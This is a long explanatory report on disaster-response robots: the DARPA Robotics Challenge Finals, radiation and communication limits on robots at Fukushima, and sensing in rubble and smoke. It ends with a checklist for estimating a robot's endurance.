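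By then, DARPA had dropped the rule that a fallen robot must get up by itself. A team could ask for a reset, in which people physically helped the robot during a run, and take a ten-minute penalty. Popular Science suspected that the organisers had relaxed the rule after watching the rehearsals, but it also reported that Pratt had already mentioned a possible time penalty in March 2015. He said the penalty would roughly represent responders sending in a second robot after the first had failed. The magazine objected that several teams took more than one penalty, which would mean bringing a squad of identical robots to a disaster.

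Pratt had also cited Tartan Rescue's robot CHIMP as essentially unable to fall. CHIMP weighed about 200 kilograms and rolled on tracks on its arms and legs, so it did not have to balance. But it fell on the first day, when it left its arms stretched out after opening the door and a change of two or three degrees in the slope of the floor tipped it over. After several minutes it got back onto its tracks, the only robot at the Finals to recover from a fall unaided. It then slipped back down the stairs twice before reaching the top, as IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* reports.

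Atkeson and his colleagues belonged to WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon. It was the only team to try every task on both days without a fall or a reset. Its robot walked slowly, taking a 40-centimetre step every four seconds. The software continually estimated the forces on the robot's body and froze the robot if it seemed about to tip over, which gave the operators time to step in.

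This saved the robot during its second run. Its right forearm broke as it started to cut the wall, which jammed the drill in place and pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the movement, and the robot went on to the next task. WPI-CMU earned 14 of the 16 points available over the two days but came only seventh, because the standings used the better run and rewarded speed. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day. Boston Dynamics, which had built the robot, repaired it, and it came second.

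The teams might have ranked differently at a real disaster site. Atkeson and colleagues argue that robots are useless for disaster recovery if people have to rescue them. Of the robots whose teams attempted every task, they thought only CHIMP and their own might have been useful, or even survived, over both days. By that standard, the winner would have failed too. They had an interest in this standard, but it is the right one for a place like Fukushima, where TEPCO had to abandon robots that got stuck. They also wrote that none of the robots, including their own, could have coped with a site as difficult as Fukushima.

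### Wheels, breakdowns and handrails

Four of the five best teams had robots that combined legs with wheels or tracks. The other team, IHMC, used a robot with only two legs. On a smooth floor, wheels are faster than legs and need much less balancing. DRC-Hubo could walk, but on flat ground it knelt and rolled on wheels at its knees and ankles. The Bonn team's robot, Momaro, had four legs that ended in steerable wheels. The team chose four legs because two-legged robots tended to fall and mostly could not get up.

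The course suited these robots because it had flat floors and light, scattered debris, and teams could choose between crossing the debris and crossing the cinder blocks. Robots with wheels took the debris, which CHIMP ploughed through. Every two-legged robot that got that far took the cinder blocks. WPI-CMU, for example, had found that a walking robot's feet jammed in the debris and that picking it up took too long. Momaro and RoboSimian attempted neither the cinder blocks nor the stairs, and each could still score seven out of eight. Atkeson and colleagues therefore leave open which mix of wheels, tracks and legs would work best in the rubble of a collapsed building.

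Seven teams used versions of Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics built for the contest. Their scores ranged from zero to a perfect eight. A forecast of what a particular robot can do therefore depends heavily on who programs and operates it.

Atlas often broke down. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for an average of hours, or at most days, before it needed repair. The team could not repair it themselves, so they often ran it with broken parts. Its two new electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team had planned to use both hands for the drill because this was more reliable when both arms worked, but they later called that plan a big mistake. The forearm motors also overheated and shut down. KAIST and Schaft, the winners of the two events, had both paid close attention to cooling. KAIST, for example, cooled its robot's motors with air.

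A robot that fails every few hours can finish a one-hour run, and its team has a good chance of a second run after repairs. It would be much less useful to a plant owner who needed it for several days.

No team's robot held the handrail on the stairs, or steadied itself against a wall or door frame, as a person would. IHMC decided against using the rail because the force sensors in Atlas's wrists were faulty and friction in its arms made it hard to control how hard they pushed. A stiff arm that applies the wrong force to a rail can push the robot over.

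The control software made this harder. A balance controller calculates how hard each joint should push, given where the robot touches the ground. When a hand grasps a rail, the new point of contact abruptly changes the calculation, which can make the joints jerk. WPI-CMU reduced this problem by keeping all possible contacts in the calculation and gradually changing how much each one counted.

Four teams, including KAIST and WPI-CMU, had their robots lean on the vehicle while getting out. WPI-CMU's method worked all four times the team used it in Pomona. Other Atlas teams had their robots balance on one foot instead. Extra contact also carries risks. CHIMP, for example, got caught on its vehicle.

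### Failure or progress?

Popular Science called the contest a failure. KAIST's robot spent most of its winning run standing still, and the magazine's reporter thought his kindergarten-age daughter could have done the eight tasks in ten minutes. He counted that DARPA had made all but one of the original tasks easier. The public paid little attention, and those who did mostly saw robots falling over.

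His comparison with 2012 is slightly too harsh. Popular Science used a list from Virginia Tech, one of the competitors, that required robots to climb into the vehicle and leave the building through the hole they had cut. DARPA's official call, as Hizook reproduced it, included neither requirement. This discrepancy does not affect his comparison for the ladder, the concrete panel or the pump.

The contest's defenders did not deny the falls. Atkeson and colleagues complained of superficial coverage, with an IEEE Spectrum video of falling robots getting 1.4 million views in a month and one from DARPA getting 140,000. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* pointed out that the Trials had few falls to film only because safety lines caught the robots. Another Robohub article, *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), praised the robots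 for useful work such as operating power tools. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, called the Finals the beginning of a future in which robots would help people reduce the toll of disasters.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts but judged them by different standards. Popular Science compared the Finals with the 2012 list, and by that standard DARPA clearly fell short. But the list was a goal, and Pratt had never forecast that robots would achieve it within three years. He correctly forecast that no robot would succeed completely at the first attempt and that the robots at the Finals would be far from ready for real disasters, though he was too pessimistic about the Trials. The clearest forecasting errors were DARPA's claim about autonomy and Pratt's remark that CHIMP essentially could not fall. The contest is therefore weak evidence that experts exaggerated what robots could do, and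 much better evidence that ambitious goals can raise expectations that the experts don't share.

### Why no second contest followed

Both DARPA and its critics compared the contest to DARPA's races for driverless cars. In March 2004 no car finished a 150-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered about seven miles. DARPA did not award the $1 million prize, and it held another race in October 2005. The new course was harder in some respects, with more obstacles and several tunnels, but five vehicles finished. In 2007 driverless cars drove through a mock city among other traffic.

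Before the Trials, DARPA wrote that self-driving cars had improved extraordinarily between its 2004 and 2005 races, and it expected the Trials to begin a similar change in robotics. This comparison matched the Trials to the 2004 race and the Finals to the 2005 race. Popular Science thought the Finals were more like the 2004 race, and it called for another contest with compulsory falls so that teams would build sturdier robots.

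DARPA answered that there was "never a plan" to continue after June 2015, because it held such events to "prove the possible". It said that international activities would continue the effort. Pratt, who was about to leave the programme, had said earlier that DARPA gave technology a push and relied on companies to turn it into products. Google's purchase of Schaft suggested that companies were interested.

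The easier tasks may also have reduced the pressure for another round. No one finished in 2004 and the prize went unclaimed, whereas in 2015 three robots completed the course and DARPA awarded all $3.5 million in prizes. If the robots had still had to climb a ladder, break through concrete and replace a pump, quite possibly none would have finished, and DARPA would have had a stronger reason to try again.

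A second contest in 2016 would probably not have repeated the cars' success. The car teams started with vehicles that already ran reliably, so they could concentrate on sensors and software. Many of the robotics teams were still struggling with the robot itself, and their robots had to do eight very different tasks. A Hizook reader had warned in 2012 that even the cars had needed two attempts, in a field researchers understood much better than manipulation.

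Later progress also suggests that one more year would not have been enough. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes more than a decade of work at IHMC, the runner-up. The lab's robot Nadia went through three doors in a row in July 2024, nine years after the Finals, and the results for 2026 include fully automatic, repeatable door traversals. IHMC is only one laboratory, and a large prize might have sped up its work, but some of the later gains depended on methods that the 2015 teams did not have. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) calls the difference between IHMC's Atlas and the current one "night-and-day" and attributes the new robot's smooth walk to neural networks trained in huge numbers of simulations. Engineers had previously written equations for each movement.

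DARPA later ran another robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge, but its tasks were mapping, navigating and searching underground, not using tools. Pratt now heads the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). In TRI's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, he says better AI is helping humanoids advance, but warns that reasoning, limited data and hype are still obstacles to large-scale use.

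Robots progressed much faster on a recent set of challenges for humanoids, the "Humanoid Olympics" proposed by Benjie Holson. He expected the hardest of his tasks to take a year or a year and a half, but he told Scientific American that robots had done almost all of them within three months. He has since published a harder set. However, at least one of his challenges takes place at a kitchen stove, where a robot has good light, a level floor and someone nearby to pick it up if it falls.

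## Radiation, cables and radio links: estimating how long a robot keeps working

At Fukushima, one robot's camera failed, another's track jammed and a third's cable snapped. Before a robot goes in, a forecaster can estimate how long it would run before several such problems stop it, and the shortest of those times sets its working life. A robot with a three-hour battery will work for at most three hours, even if its electronics could survive for months.

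Radiation is the easiest limit to calculate, because engineers can measure how fast a robot receives a dose and test how much its parts tolerate.

### How gamma rays damage a robot

Gamma rays pass through a robot's casing and free electric charges inside its chips. Some of the charge gets trapped in the insulating layers and builds up, changing how the transistors switch until the chip makes errors or stops working. This damage depends on the total dose. A single charged particle can also disturb a chip with a pulse of current, but *Radiation Tolerance of Robots* (Kawatsuma, 2016) treats this as less important for robots because such particles cannot reach the chips directly.

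Both the dose rate and the total dose affect cameras. Gamma rays hitting the sensor make white speckles in the image that change from frame to frame. The speckles multiply as the dose rate rises and disappear when the robot leaves the radiation, but the total dose damages the sensor permanently. In optical fibre, radiation creates defects in the glass that absorb light and weaken the signal.

Radiation usually disables a robot's processor or camera first, because other parts tolerate much higher doses. *Radiation Tolerance and Management Method of Robots* (Kawatsuma and Asama, 2016) compares parts using a Japanese database of tests from the 1980s and 1990s. It puts the tolerance of semiconductors at 10 gray, a deliberately low estimate, and that of cables and oil at about 10,000 gray or more. Processors and memory chips tolerated 20 to 100 gray, and camera sensors 10 to 100.

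### The formula

If a robot stays in one place, its life is simple to work out:

lifetime in hours = tolerated dose in gray ÷ dose rate in gray per hour

For gamma rays, one gray is roughly one sievert, and engineers often use the two units interchangeably. If the dose rate varies along the route, the forecaster multiplies the rate on each stretch by the time spent there and adds the results. For example, a robot that spends two hours at 1 gray an hour and ten minutes at 60 gray an hour receives 2 + 10 = 12 gray, most of it in those ten minutes.

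Estimating how long a robot will keep working in radiation requires the total dose it can withstand as well as the dose rate. Asahi Shimbun reported that the Japanese robots built after the Tokaimura accident could withstand 10 sieverts an hour, but did not say for how long. *A Performance Evaluation of a Notebook PC* (Cho and Jeong, 2014) gives the design life of the robots' control units as 20 gray, or two hours at that rate.

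The estimate should also use the dose rate where the robot will work. Cho and Jeong argue that a robot sent to open vent valves in a nuclear accident should work at more than 150 sieverts an hour, because instruments at Fukushima recorded such levels. But those instruments were inside the containment vessels, and Cho and Jeong note that the PackBots worked outside, at much lower levels. The workers who tried to vent Unit 1 measured about 1 sievert an hour before their meter went off its scale. A robot that can tolerate 20 grays would last eight minutes at 150 sieverts an hour and 20 hours at 1 sievert an hour.

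Radiation damage can also appear late. Cho and Jeong exposed a laptop to 150 gray an hour, and its screen went black after roughly an hour and a half, at a total dose of about 225 gray. When they restarted it away from the source, it ran normally for about four hours, then began opening and closing programs by itself. A robot that seems to work normally after a mission may therefore not be fit for the next one.

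### What failed in Quince

The Quince team tested the robot's own parts, so it did not have to rely on the old database. In April 2011 Keiji Nagatani, Eiji Koyanagi and colleagues took the parts to a JAEA laboratory and exposed them to a cobalt-60 source while they were running (Koyanagi 2012). On 15 April the main electronics received 20 gray an hour for five hours, and everything still worked. Five days later the team repeated the exposure, bringing the total to 200 gray. It also placed a set of sensors closer to the source, where they received 200 gray in a single session.

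| Part | Total dose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laser range scanner | About 124 gray | Stopped responding and never worked again |
| Small colour camera made for cars | About 169 gray | Colours changed, then it would not restart |
| Another model of range scanner | Exact dose not given | Sent data, but with too much noise to be useful |
| Processor board, battery, radio, network hub and video server | 200 gray | Still working |
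| Motor-control electronics | 200 gray | Still working, though the team did not run the motors |

Koyanagi concluded that Quince's electronics could withstand about 200 gray. That is true of the processor, but the camera, which operators need to see where the robot is going, failed at a lower dose. Kawatsuma and Asama set Quince's working limit at 150 to 200 gray, but the scanner failed at a dose below that range. The team also tested only one sample of most parts, and chips from different production batches vary. A forecaster should start from the weakest part that the mission needs, then allow a margin.

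The exact radiation limit hardly mattered for Quince's actual missions. Koyanagi suggested a safety factor of five, which would lower the limit from 200 gray to 40. The robot passed through spots of up to 370 millisieverts an hour, but the average was about 20 to 30. Its battery lasted about three hours, and a mission of that length gave it 60 to 90 millisieverts. Even at 90 millisieverts per mission, it could have made more than 400 missions before reaching 40 gray.

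Ordinary machines needed stricter limits because nobody had time to test each one. In April 2011, Kawatsuma and Asama proposed limits of 20 gray for remote-controlled construction machines and 30 gray for other robots. The limit was lower for construction machines because a broken excavator blocks the road, whereas workers can carry a small robot out or push it aside. Operators were to fix a dosimeter near the electronics and replace the circuits before the machine reached its limit.

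### How a wrong reading changed the answer

In early 2017 TEPCO found much higher dose rates inside the containment vessel of Unit 2, most of which it estimated by counting the speckles in camera images. On 16 February it used small dosimeters on the scorpion robot instead. It published corrections that July in *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017).

| Date of reading | Method | First figure, gray per hour | Corrected figure |
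|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Camera noise | 530 | 70 (range 50 to 90) |
| 9 February | Camera noise | 650 | 80 (range 50 to 100) |
| 16 February | Dosimeters | 210 | 70 |

Two mistakes had inflated the camera estimates. TEPCO's staff had lowered the brightness at which a pixel counted as a speckle, to check the equipment in a place with little radiation, and had not changed it back. Correcting this reduced the highest figure from 650 to 180. They had also calibrated the method with cobalt-60, but most of the radiation in the vessel came from caesium-137, which makes more speckles for the same dose. Correcting this too reduced the figure to 80. The dosimeter figure was too high because one of the four sensors consistently read higher than the others.

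The effect on a robot's predicted life is large. The cleaning robot that took the 650 reading was designed to withstand 100 sieverts an hour for 10 hours, or 1,000 gray in total (TEPCO 2017). The table compares this robot with two that are less resistant to radiation.

| Tolerated dose | Life at 650 gray per hour | Life at 80 gray per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 gray (the 2011 limit for ordinary robots) | 3 minutes | 23 minutes |
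| 169 gray (Quince's camera) | 16 minutes | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 1,000 gray (the cleaning robot's design) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 12 hours 30 minutes |

The cleaning robot's camera went dark after about two hours. At the corrected dose rate, it had received at most about 160 gray by then, a sixth of what the robot was designed to withstand. If radiation darkened the picture, as TEPCO said, the camera was much weaker than its specification. The forecast of its life had looked accurate in February because the dose rate was then put at 650 gray an hour, which gives 1,300 gray over two hours, a little more than the design figure. The overestimates of the dose rate and of the camera's tolerance had roughly cancelled out.

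Something else may have darkened the picture. But TEPCO had similar trouble with the cameras for its 22-metre arm, which were less resistant to radiation than their manufacturer had specified. Forecasters should therefore treat the tolerated dose as uncertain too, unless someone has tested the same model.

TEPCO had given the 650 reading a 30% margin of error, or a range of about 455 to 845. That margin covered only the scatter in the calibration tests, so it left out any error from a wrong setting or the wrong radiation source. Two other estimates gave reason to doubt the readings at the time. In August 2013 TEPCO had estimated only 20 to 40 gray an hour in the vessel. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) shows that on 16 February camera noise gave 5 to 13 sieverts an hour where the dosimeters gave 210, at least 16 times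 as much. When two methods disagree this widely, a forecaster should calculate the robot's life with both.

The position of the dosimeter also matters. Before the scorpion's mission, TEPCO (2017) warned that the robot's dosimeter, which was attached to the cable and could touch the floor, might measure deposits on the floor instead of the surroundings. Quince's dosimeter was about 80 centimetres from the electronics, and its rubber tracks picked up enough contamination that the team once had to replace them in a hurry.

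### Shielding and hardened parts

Lead can shield the electronics, but it is heavy. According to Cho and Jeong, 40 millimetres of lead reduce cobalt-60's gamma rays to a tenth, which would make the electronics last ten times as long. A lead box with walls that thick around a ten-centimetre cube of electronics weighs about 55 kilograms, twice as much as Quince. Caesium-137 emits weaker gamma rays, so the walls could be thinner at Fukushima, but a camera would still need an opening in the lead.

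Koyanagi decided that Quince did not need shielding heavy enough to spoil its mobility. That is hard to reconcile with another account, which describes a 21-kilogram lead cover. Nuclear Engineering International lists a simpler camera without moving parts and a more reliable power supply among the modifications, but no lead.

Engineers can also move the electronics away from the radiation, as Kawatsuma and Asama describe for a two-armed manipulator for nuclear fuel plants. Its motors and sensors then needed more than 100 wires running for tens or hundreds of metres, in a thick cable that was awkward to handle. Such a cable is acceptable for a machine fixed in one room but not for a small robot on a staircase.

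Radiation-hardened chips avoid the weight of shielding. The United States developed some for military use, but Kawatsuma and Asama found that they were expensive, that their design was unpublished, and that their resistance to radiation was not guaranteed. Buyers also had to return the chips after use or prove they had destroyed them, and recovering chips from a contaminated robot would expose workers to radiation. A Japanese nuclear agency tried to make its own, but would have had to keep redesigning them as commercial chips improved.

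Another option is to replace one complex chip with several simple ones, which tolerate more radiation but take up more space and do less computing. The loss of computing matters more for a robot that plans its own movements than for one that a person steers. Kawatsuma and Asama preferred to use the most radiation-tolerant commercial chips and add circuits that correct for the damage, for example by regularly measuring how far an amplifier has drifted and resetting it.

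Much tougher parts exist for some purposes. In *Irradiation Test Progress for the ITER Maintenance Robot*, Noguchi, Anzai and colleagues list acceptable radiation doses for parts of a robot that will maintain the ITER fusion reactor. These include 10 million gray for a grease, 3.1 million for an optical fibre that carries images and 2 million for a camera, although the camera's figure comes from a catalogue. The list covers motors, cables, lubricants and optics, but not the robot's control computer.

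### How many robots did radiation kill?

By March 2015, four years after the accident, TEPCO and its contractors had sent nearly 50 robots and remote-controlled construction machines into the plant. Kawatsuma and Asama found no confirmed case in which radiation damage kept a machine from returning. This is partly because operators used dose limits to decide when to stop, and partly because most of the machines worked outside the containment vessels.

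Radiation did more harm inside the vessels, but only one of the four well-documented losses up to 2017 followed radiation damage, to a camera on the second robot sent into Unit 1 in 2015. Quince's cable broke, and the other two robots got stuck. The magazine CIO put radiation first in 2017, when it described robots that had "succumbed to massive amounts of radiation or got stuck in rubble".

Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a forecaster who calculates only the radiation limit will miss the most common way of losing a robot. They also suggest that the camera will fail before the motors. But Taskin Padir, a roboticist at Northeastern University, told CIO that nobody knows in advance which part will fail first at such high radiation levels, or how much shielding is enough.

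Even a camera failure can be hard to explain. After the cameras on the debris-retrieval device stopped working in September 2024, TEPCO pulled the device back and inspected them but found no visible damage (*Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval*, 2024).

### Cable or radio

A cable can supply power, carry pictures and commands, and serve as a rope. CRASAR recommends cables for small robots searching collapsed buildings, partly because the robot usually enters from the top and has to be lowered. But a cable drags behind the robot, catches on corners and limits how far the robot can go. Radio leaves the robot free to move until concrete or steel blocks the signal.

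In April 2011 the Quince team tested the robot's radios and other transmitters at a reactor at the Hamaoka plant that was being prepared for decommissioning. Koyanagi reports that the link worked only where there was a clear line of sight between the two antennas. Staff could use cordless phones indoors only because the plant had 100 to 250 antennas. To drive a robot everywhere by radio, the team would have had to install several hundred more.

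Quince's team chose a cable about 500 metres long. The robot had seven cameras and needed at least 30 million bits a second, more than 3,000 times the 9,600 bits a second that DARPA allowed most of the time indoors at its 2015 Finals. The team tried optical fibre and several kinds of network cable, then settled on a twisted pair of copper wires, using the technology that carries broadband over telephone lines.

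On 20 October 2011, Quince climbed to the third floor of Unit 2 to check equipment and then to the fifth to survey the area around the fuel pool. On the way back, its cable caught on part of the building on the third floor. The motor that wound in the cable overloaded at the same time, and the cable broke. Quince was programmed to stop all its motors within a second of losing contact, which kept it from running out of control but also prevented it from returning.

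The next two Quinces, which went to the plant in February 2012, had a radio as well as a cable, and an automatic winder to prevent tangles. If one robot's cable broke and the other robot could get close to it, operators could steer both through the surviving cable, using radio only for the short gap between them. This made them less likely to lose a robot to a broken cable. Another company's robot at the plant received the same system.

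A cable doesn't guarantee recovery either. TEPCO planned to pull the scorpion back by its cable if it could not go on. According to *Robot stuck in Fukushima No. 2 reactor on 1st try, abandoned*, the operators pulled it back to a place with fewer obstacles, but it then got stuck there permanently.

### Rubble and mines

The robots used at the World Trade Center in 2001 had trouble with both cables and radio links. The smallest robots depended on cables for power and control. The cables tangled, but they also held the robots as they descended into the rubble. The only robot that crews never recovered from the rubble was wireless. It lost its control signal and had no software to make it move to find the signal again.

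Those robots also wore out. CRASAR writes that early rescue robots often ran for less than 20 hours between failures, and the last one at the site stopped working on 2 October, three weeks after the attacks. If breakdowns happen at random, the chance of finishing a mission is e^(−t/m), where t is the mission's length and m is the mean time between failures. If m is 20 hours, a robot has an 86% chance of finishing a three-hour mission and a 61% chance of finishing a ten-hour one.

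Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017) report in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface With Network Connectivity Awareness* that such early experience led one study to advise against wireless robots altogether because of dropouts. They still thought wireless robots worth having for their flexibility, so they tried to help operators avoid the dropouts. Their robot had a directional antenna at each corner. Software compared the four signals to estimate the direction in which the signal got stronger, and showed that direction as a coloured border around the video.

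In eight short trials, the estimate correctly predicted whether the signal would improve or worsen 78% of the time. In a maze, operators with the coloured border found more objects and aborted fewer missions because of lost connections than operators with an ordinary signal bar. The tests took place indoors with a small wheeled robot, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform among steel and rubble, but the method adds almost no weight to the robot.

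In mines, robots also face distance, mud and water. Sultan, Sultan and Sadad (2026), in *Zephyron*, report that when Zhao and colleagues tested a coal-mine rescue robot underground, it slipped and strayed from its path, and the crew had trouble with both the radio relays and the cable. After the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River mine in November 2010, an army robot broke down about 550 metres inside because water got into it, which a better cable or radio would not have prevented.

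### Exploring out of contact

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, tested a different answer to the radio problem. Teams sent groups of robots underground to find objects such as backpacks and dummies of survivors, with one person supervising each group. The robots dropped small radio relays to extend the network. They kept exploring on their own beyond the last relay, then came back into range to transmit their findings.

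Teams scored a point for each object they located to within five metres. In the September 2021 final, each team had an hour to look for 40 objects. CERBERUS, an international team with walking and flying robots, and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23, and CERBERUS won the tie-break. MARBLE came third with 18.

The best teams therefore found more than half the objects on a course where nobody could have steered every robot continuously. Losing the signal no longer had to end a mission, as it did for the wireless robot in 2001. But operating without constant contact works best for searching, because a report that arrives ten minutes late is still useful. An operator using a robot to turn a valve needs to see what is happening as it happens, and a robot that falls beyond the last relay cannot transmit its location.

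How far a robot can work depends on both the range of its radio and what it does when it loses contact. A robot that stops can work only within radio range, while one that can retrace its path can go further, at some risk of not returning.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Much recent research on robots in radiation is about avoiding the dose. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes a robot dog that estimates where a gamma source is as it walks, so that its users can plan a route around the areas with the highest dose. In one set of tests, the area of uncertainty around the estimated source was 1.2% to 3.5% of the whole space. The robot's body blocks some of the gamma rays, depending on which way it faces, which can also make dose readings wrong.

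The same paper reports radiation tolerances for two current machines. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, was still working after 413 rem, or about 4 gray, so its tolerance is at least that high. This dose is 82 times a worker's annual limit, but Spot would receive it in about three minutes at 80 gray an hour. The power circuits of a small computer common in cheap mobile robots began to malfunction at about 111 gray. Quince's processor board survived 200 gray in 2011, so newer electronics are not necessarily tougher.

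*A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) converts the current dose rate into a danger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means radiation that could damage the robot instantly. The score gives an operator a simple warning, but because it depends only on the dose rate, it would not show that the robot's camera was about to fail after long exposure to moderate radiation. For that, the operator also needs the total dose the robot has received.

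Radio links are still a practical problem too, as the German team found at the chemical plant.

### A checklist for estimating endurance

1. Write down the route and the time on each stretch, including waiting and the way back.
2. Find the dose rate where the electronics will be, preferably by two methods. If they disagree, do the calculation with both.
3. Find the weakest part that the mission needs, which will often be the camera. Use a test of that model if there is one, and divide the result by a safety factor. Koyanagi's was five.
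4. Subtract the dose from earlier missions, then divide what remains by the dose rate.
5. Compare the answer with the battery life, and use the mean time between failures to estimate the chance of a breakdown.
6. Check the length of the cable and count the corners and stairs where it could catch. For radio, assume that the signal ends at the first thick wall unless somebody has tested it in a similar building.
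7. Find out what the robot does when it loses contact, and whether anything can fetch it.
8. Take the shortest limit as the longest the robot is likely to work, then estimate separately the chance that it gets stuck before then.

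## Judging what a robot can perceive in rubble, smoke and dark water

Two of the three tracked robots that TEPCO abandoned inside Fukushima's containment vessels got stuck before radiation disabled them. Better information about the surface ahead might have kept them from getting stuck. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate what a robot and its operators can detect at the site, as well as how long the robot will run.

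A robot first has to locate itself. Satellite navigation rarely works indoors, and counting the turns of the wheels or tracks gives the wrong distance whenever they slip. Most robots therefore build a map from laser or camera data as they move, and find their position by matching each new scan to it.

The robot or its operator also has to judge which surfaces will bear the robot's weight. A self-driving car can rely on some knowledge of how roads are laid out and seldom has to climb over anything. Delmerico and colleagues point out that robots at disaster sites have neither advantage.

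To do physical work, a robot needs to identify an object and find a way to grip it. A clear picture may not be enough, as TEPCO found when its drones filmed lumps hanging inside Fukushima's Unit 1.

### How each sensor fails

| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible light | Darkness, dust, smoke, murky water, speckles from radiation |
| Thermal camera | Infrared light from warm objects | Surroundings as warm as a person, glass, water |
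| Laser scanner | Time for a pulse of light to return | Smoke, dust, wet or shiny surfaces |
| Sonar | Time for a pulse of sound to return under water | Echoes in tight spaces, objects too small for its coarse picture |
| Touch and force sensors | Pressure on a hand, foot or joint | Contact with any part of the robot that has no sensor |

A lamp lets a camera see in the dark, but in dust or murky water it also lights up the particles between the camera and the object, as headlights do in fog. Smoke reflects some of a laser scanner's pulses early, so it can look like a solid obstacle. A puddle or polished metal can deflect a pulse so that it never returns, or returns only after bouncing off something else, and the map may then show a hole in an intact floor.

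At the World Trade Center in 2001, the robots' cameras were only a few inches above the ground in tight, cluttered spaces, so the searchers missed several sets of human remains. Mapping software already existed, but it needed several sensors, each about the size of a coffee maker, and the most useful robots were the size of a shoebox.

Sensors have since become much smaller, but the angle of view can still be a problem. *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*, by Surmann, Daun and colleagues, describes a mission at a burnt-out metalworking factory in Berlin in February 2021. The team photographed the hall from 45 metres up, built a three-dimensional model and measured the roof openings, which seemed wide enough for a small drone. Up close, the pilots found that the fire had bent the metal hatches, which made the openings much narrower.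 The drones could not use some of them.

The drone's camera covered about 80 degrees, so its pilot could not see the edges of an opening while flying through it. The camera also could not point upwards, which made flying back out difficult. The team solved both problems by hovering a second drone over the opening to film the first. Where no drone could enter, they lowered a panoramic camera on a 1.5-metre rope.

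KHG, the German nuclear emergency organisation, uses a similar method on the ground. A small camera robot follows the main robot on every mission to give its operator an outside view, according to *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022).

Laser mapping worked well in Essen in February 2022, after a fire had burnt out 39 flats. A tracked robot mapped four flats near the suspected origin of the fire. The operator could see a model of the robot inside the map on screen, which helped avoid collisions in narrow passages. The fire was out by then, so the mission is weak evidence about mapping in smoke. The robot was also slow, taking about 45 minutes for each of the first two flats. The day before, a small drone with a 360-degree camera had filmed five flats in four and a half minutes.

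Drones can also detect changes that people on the ground might miss. During the floods of July 2021, the German team mapped the washed-out edge of the town of Erftstadt on two consecutive days. Comparing the maps showed that the water had fallen by about 40 centimetres and was giving the edge less support. Emergency crews then moved back 100 metres.

Robots usually have little sense of touch. The Atlas humanoid that Atkeson and colleagues used in the DARPA Robotics Challenge had no touch-sensitive skin, and its feet could not measure sideways forces, though measuring them would have helped it avoid slipping. At a rehearsal for the 2015 Finals, Atlas was stepping sideways through a door when the protective cage around its head caught on the frame. The software estimated that something was pushing the robot and kept both feet on the ground, but no sensor on the cage could show where the contact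 was.

### How small differences defeat a tested robot

The 2015 teams reported that small changes could make a practised movement go wrong. The winner, KAIST, had trouble because the drill bit at the contest was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell as it came off the rough terrain because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres. Differences in friction caused problems for CHIMP, a tracked robot that was supposedly almost unable to fall.

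An error of four centimetres matters because a walking robot times its weight shift to the moment its software calculates that the foot will land. If the ground is lower than calculated, the foot lands late, and the robot is already tipping. A person would usually feel the difference and bend a knee.

The problem remained even when teams built a copy of the course. At the contest, Atkeson's team had to adjust several settings that had been stable on its own copy, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Three of the leading Atlas teams also had software errors that they had not found despite extensive testing on such copies, and one of these errors contributed to a fall on the stairs.

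The same researchers had met this problem in Learning Locomotion, a separate DARPA project. Movements that worked perfectly in their laboratories often failed or became erratic on an "identical" course at DARPA's test site. The courses evidently differed in ways that affected the robots, even though their builders had tried to make them the same.

Small drops in reliability compound over a long mission. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of eight tasks 95% of the time during practice, and that the tasks are independent. It will complete all eight in 66% of runs. If an unfamiliar site lowers the rate to 85% per task, it will complete all eight in only 27% of runs.

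The 2015 robots also had help recognising objects. On most teams, an operator located the object and software then refined its position. DARPA had told the teams a lot about the door handle, valve and vehicle, so most wrote only one plan for each task and did not prepare for wide variations. Their results are therefore better evidence of what robots could do with known objects than of how they would handle an unfamiliar valve in a wrecked building.

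### Why rubble is harder than uneven ground

The rough terrain at the Finals was made of tilted cinder blocks. They were awkward to cross but solid, so a robot that measured their shape correctly could find a good place for its foot.

Loose rubble can move when a robot steps on it. Atkeson and colleagues explain that on gravel, sand or realistic rubble, a walking robot has to make its footholds by pressing the material down until it stays firm. The software therefore needs to choose places where the robot can make a good foothold, which may not be the flattest-looking ones.

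Cameras and laser scanners can measure the surface of a rubble pile but not its strength. A robot can test a spot by pressing on it before shifting its full weight, but this takes time, and the next step may still move the pile. Tracks spread a robot's weight but can still dig into loose ground, as the robot's tracks tended to do on turns in the burnt flats in Essen.

The Essen robot could also drive itself between points on a map. The team left this function off because they doubted the control system would work on the loose ground. A forecaster should therefore check whether operators have actually used an autonomous function on similar ground.

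### What learned control has changed

Many robots now walk using neural networks trained in simulation. Engineers usually vary the friction, the height of the ground and the robot's weight between simulated runs. A network trained this way has had to recover from many small errors, so a mistake of 4 centimetres is less likely to make the robot fall. Rubble that shifts and crumbles is harder to simulate accurately than a solid slope.

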